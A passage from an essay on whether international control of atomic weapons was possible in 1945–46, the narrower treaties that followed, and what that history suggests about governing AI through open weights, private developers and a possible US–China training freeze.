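On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. If that decision was final, no American plan could have succeeded, and all the diplomacy of 1946 took place after the window had closed.

Zaidi and Dafoe come close to this view. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. They think better-informed policy would probably not have helped, and that only a very different history would have, such as one in which the Soviet Union was content to be the junior power. Holloway is similarly doubtful. His Wilson Center article ends with Gromyko's reflection, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his.

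Others think there was a chance earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb and start talks before it was built. They refused, and Roosevelt wondered afterwards whether Bohr was a security risk. In *A World Destroyed* (1975), Martin Sherwin took Bohr's proposal seriously as a lost opportunity, though an uncertain one. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States.

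The difficulty with Bohr's proposal is that Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies. He would have learned something about American intentions from an official approach, but little about the bomb, and he would still have had his reasons for wanting one.

The order of August 1945 is weaker evidence against a window than it first appears, because a government that might accept a treaty still has good reason to build bombs while it negotiates, in case the talks fail. The United States also kept making bombs throughout the talks. Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors is better evidence, but Washington never offered to stop making bombs before the controls were working, so nobody can be certain how he would have answered such an offer.

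The window was probably only half open. Enforcement was more practical in 1946 than it would ever be again, because the Soviet Union had not yet made any plutonium to hide. If inspectors can account for 95% of a country's plutonium and a bomb needs 6 kilograms, the missing 5% is enough for one bomb when the country has 120 kilograms, and for a hundred when it has 12 tons. In 1955 the Soviet government acknowledged that secret bomb-making could escape any system of control.

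The political half of the window had closed by the middle of 1946. By then, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the US administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The last realistic chance, if there ever was one, came three years before the Soviet test, which most people would choose as the moment the window closed.

### The agreements that came later

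Governments did reach nuclear agreements afterwards, and each was narrower than the plans of 1946.

- The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. It owns no mines or reactors. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert material from peaceful uses to weapons.
- The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. The negotiators had failed to agree on how many inspections underground tests would require, so they left those tests out.
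- The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspectors, while the five that had tested them kept theirs and promised to negotiate disarmament.

None of these agreements required Washington or Moscow to give up its bombs first, the demand over which both plans had failed in 1946. Once both countries had nuclear weapons, they also shared an interest in keeping others from getting them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the treaty and partly because American allies could rely on American protection.

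One window therefore closed, if it had ever been open, and others opened later, some because the first had closed. The world faced great danger in the meantime. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis came before the test ban.

AI may not follow the same course. After August 1949, a third country still needed uranium, reactors and years of work to make its first bomb, so inspectors under the later agreements had something scarce to monitor. But if a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, the next user needs only a download and a small cluster.

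Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences. Governments owned the early atomic programmes, while private companies lead in AI and already sell it worldwide. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger. A country that can survive a first strike and retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, which made limits easier to accept. Nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a state.

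Some differences are more encouraging. The United States and China know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946. Neither has a monopoly on AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the atomic powers might have reached a bargain more easily as equals. Under a freeze on training, both sides would also stop at the same time, whereas in 1946 only one side had atomic weapons to destroy.
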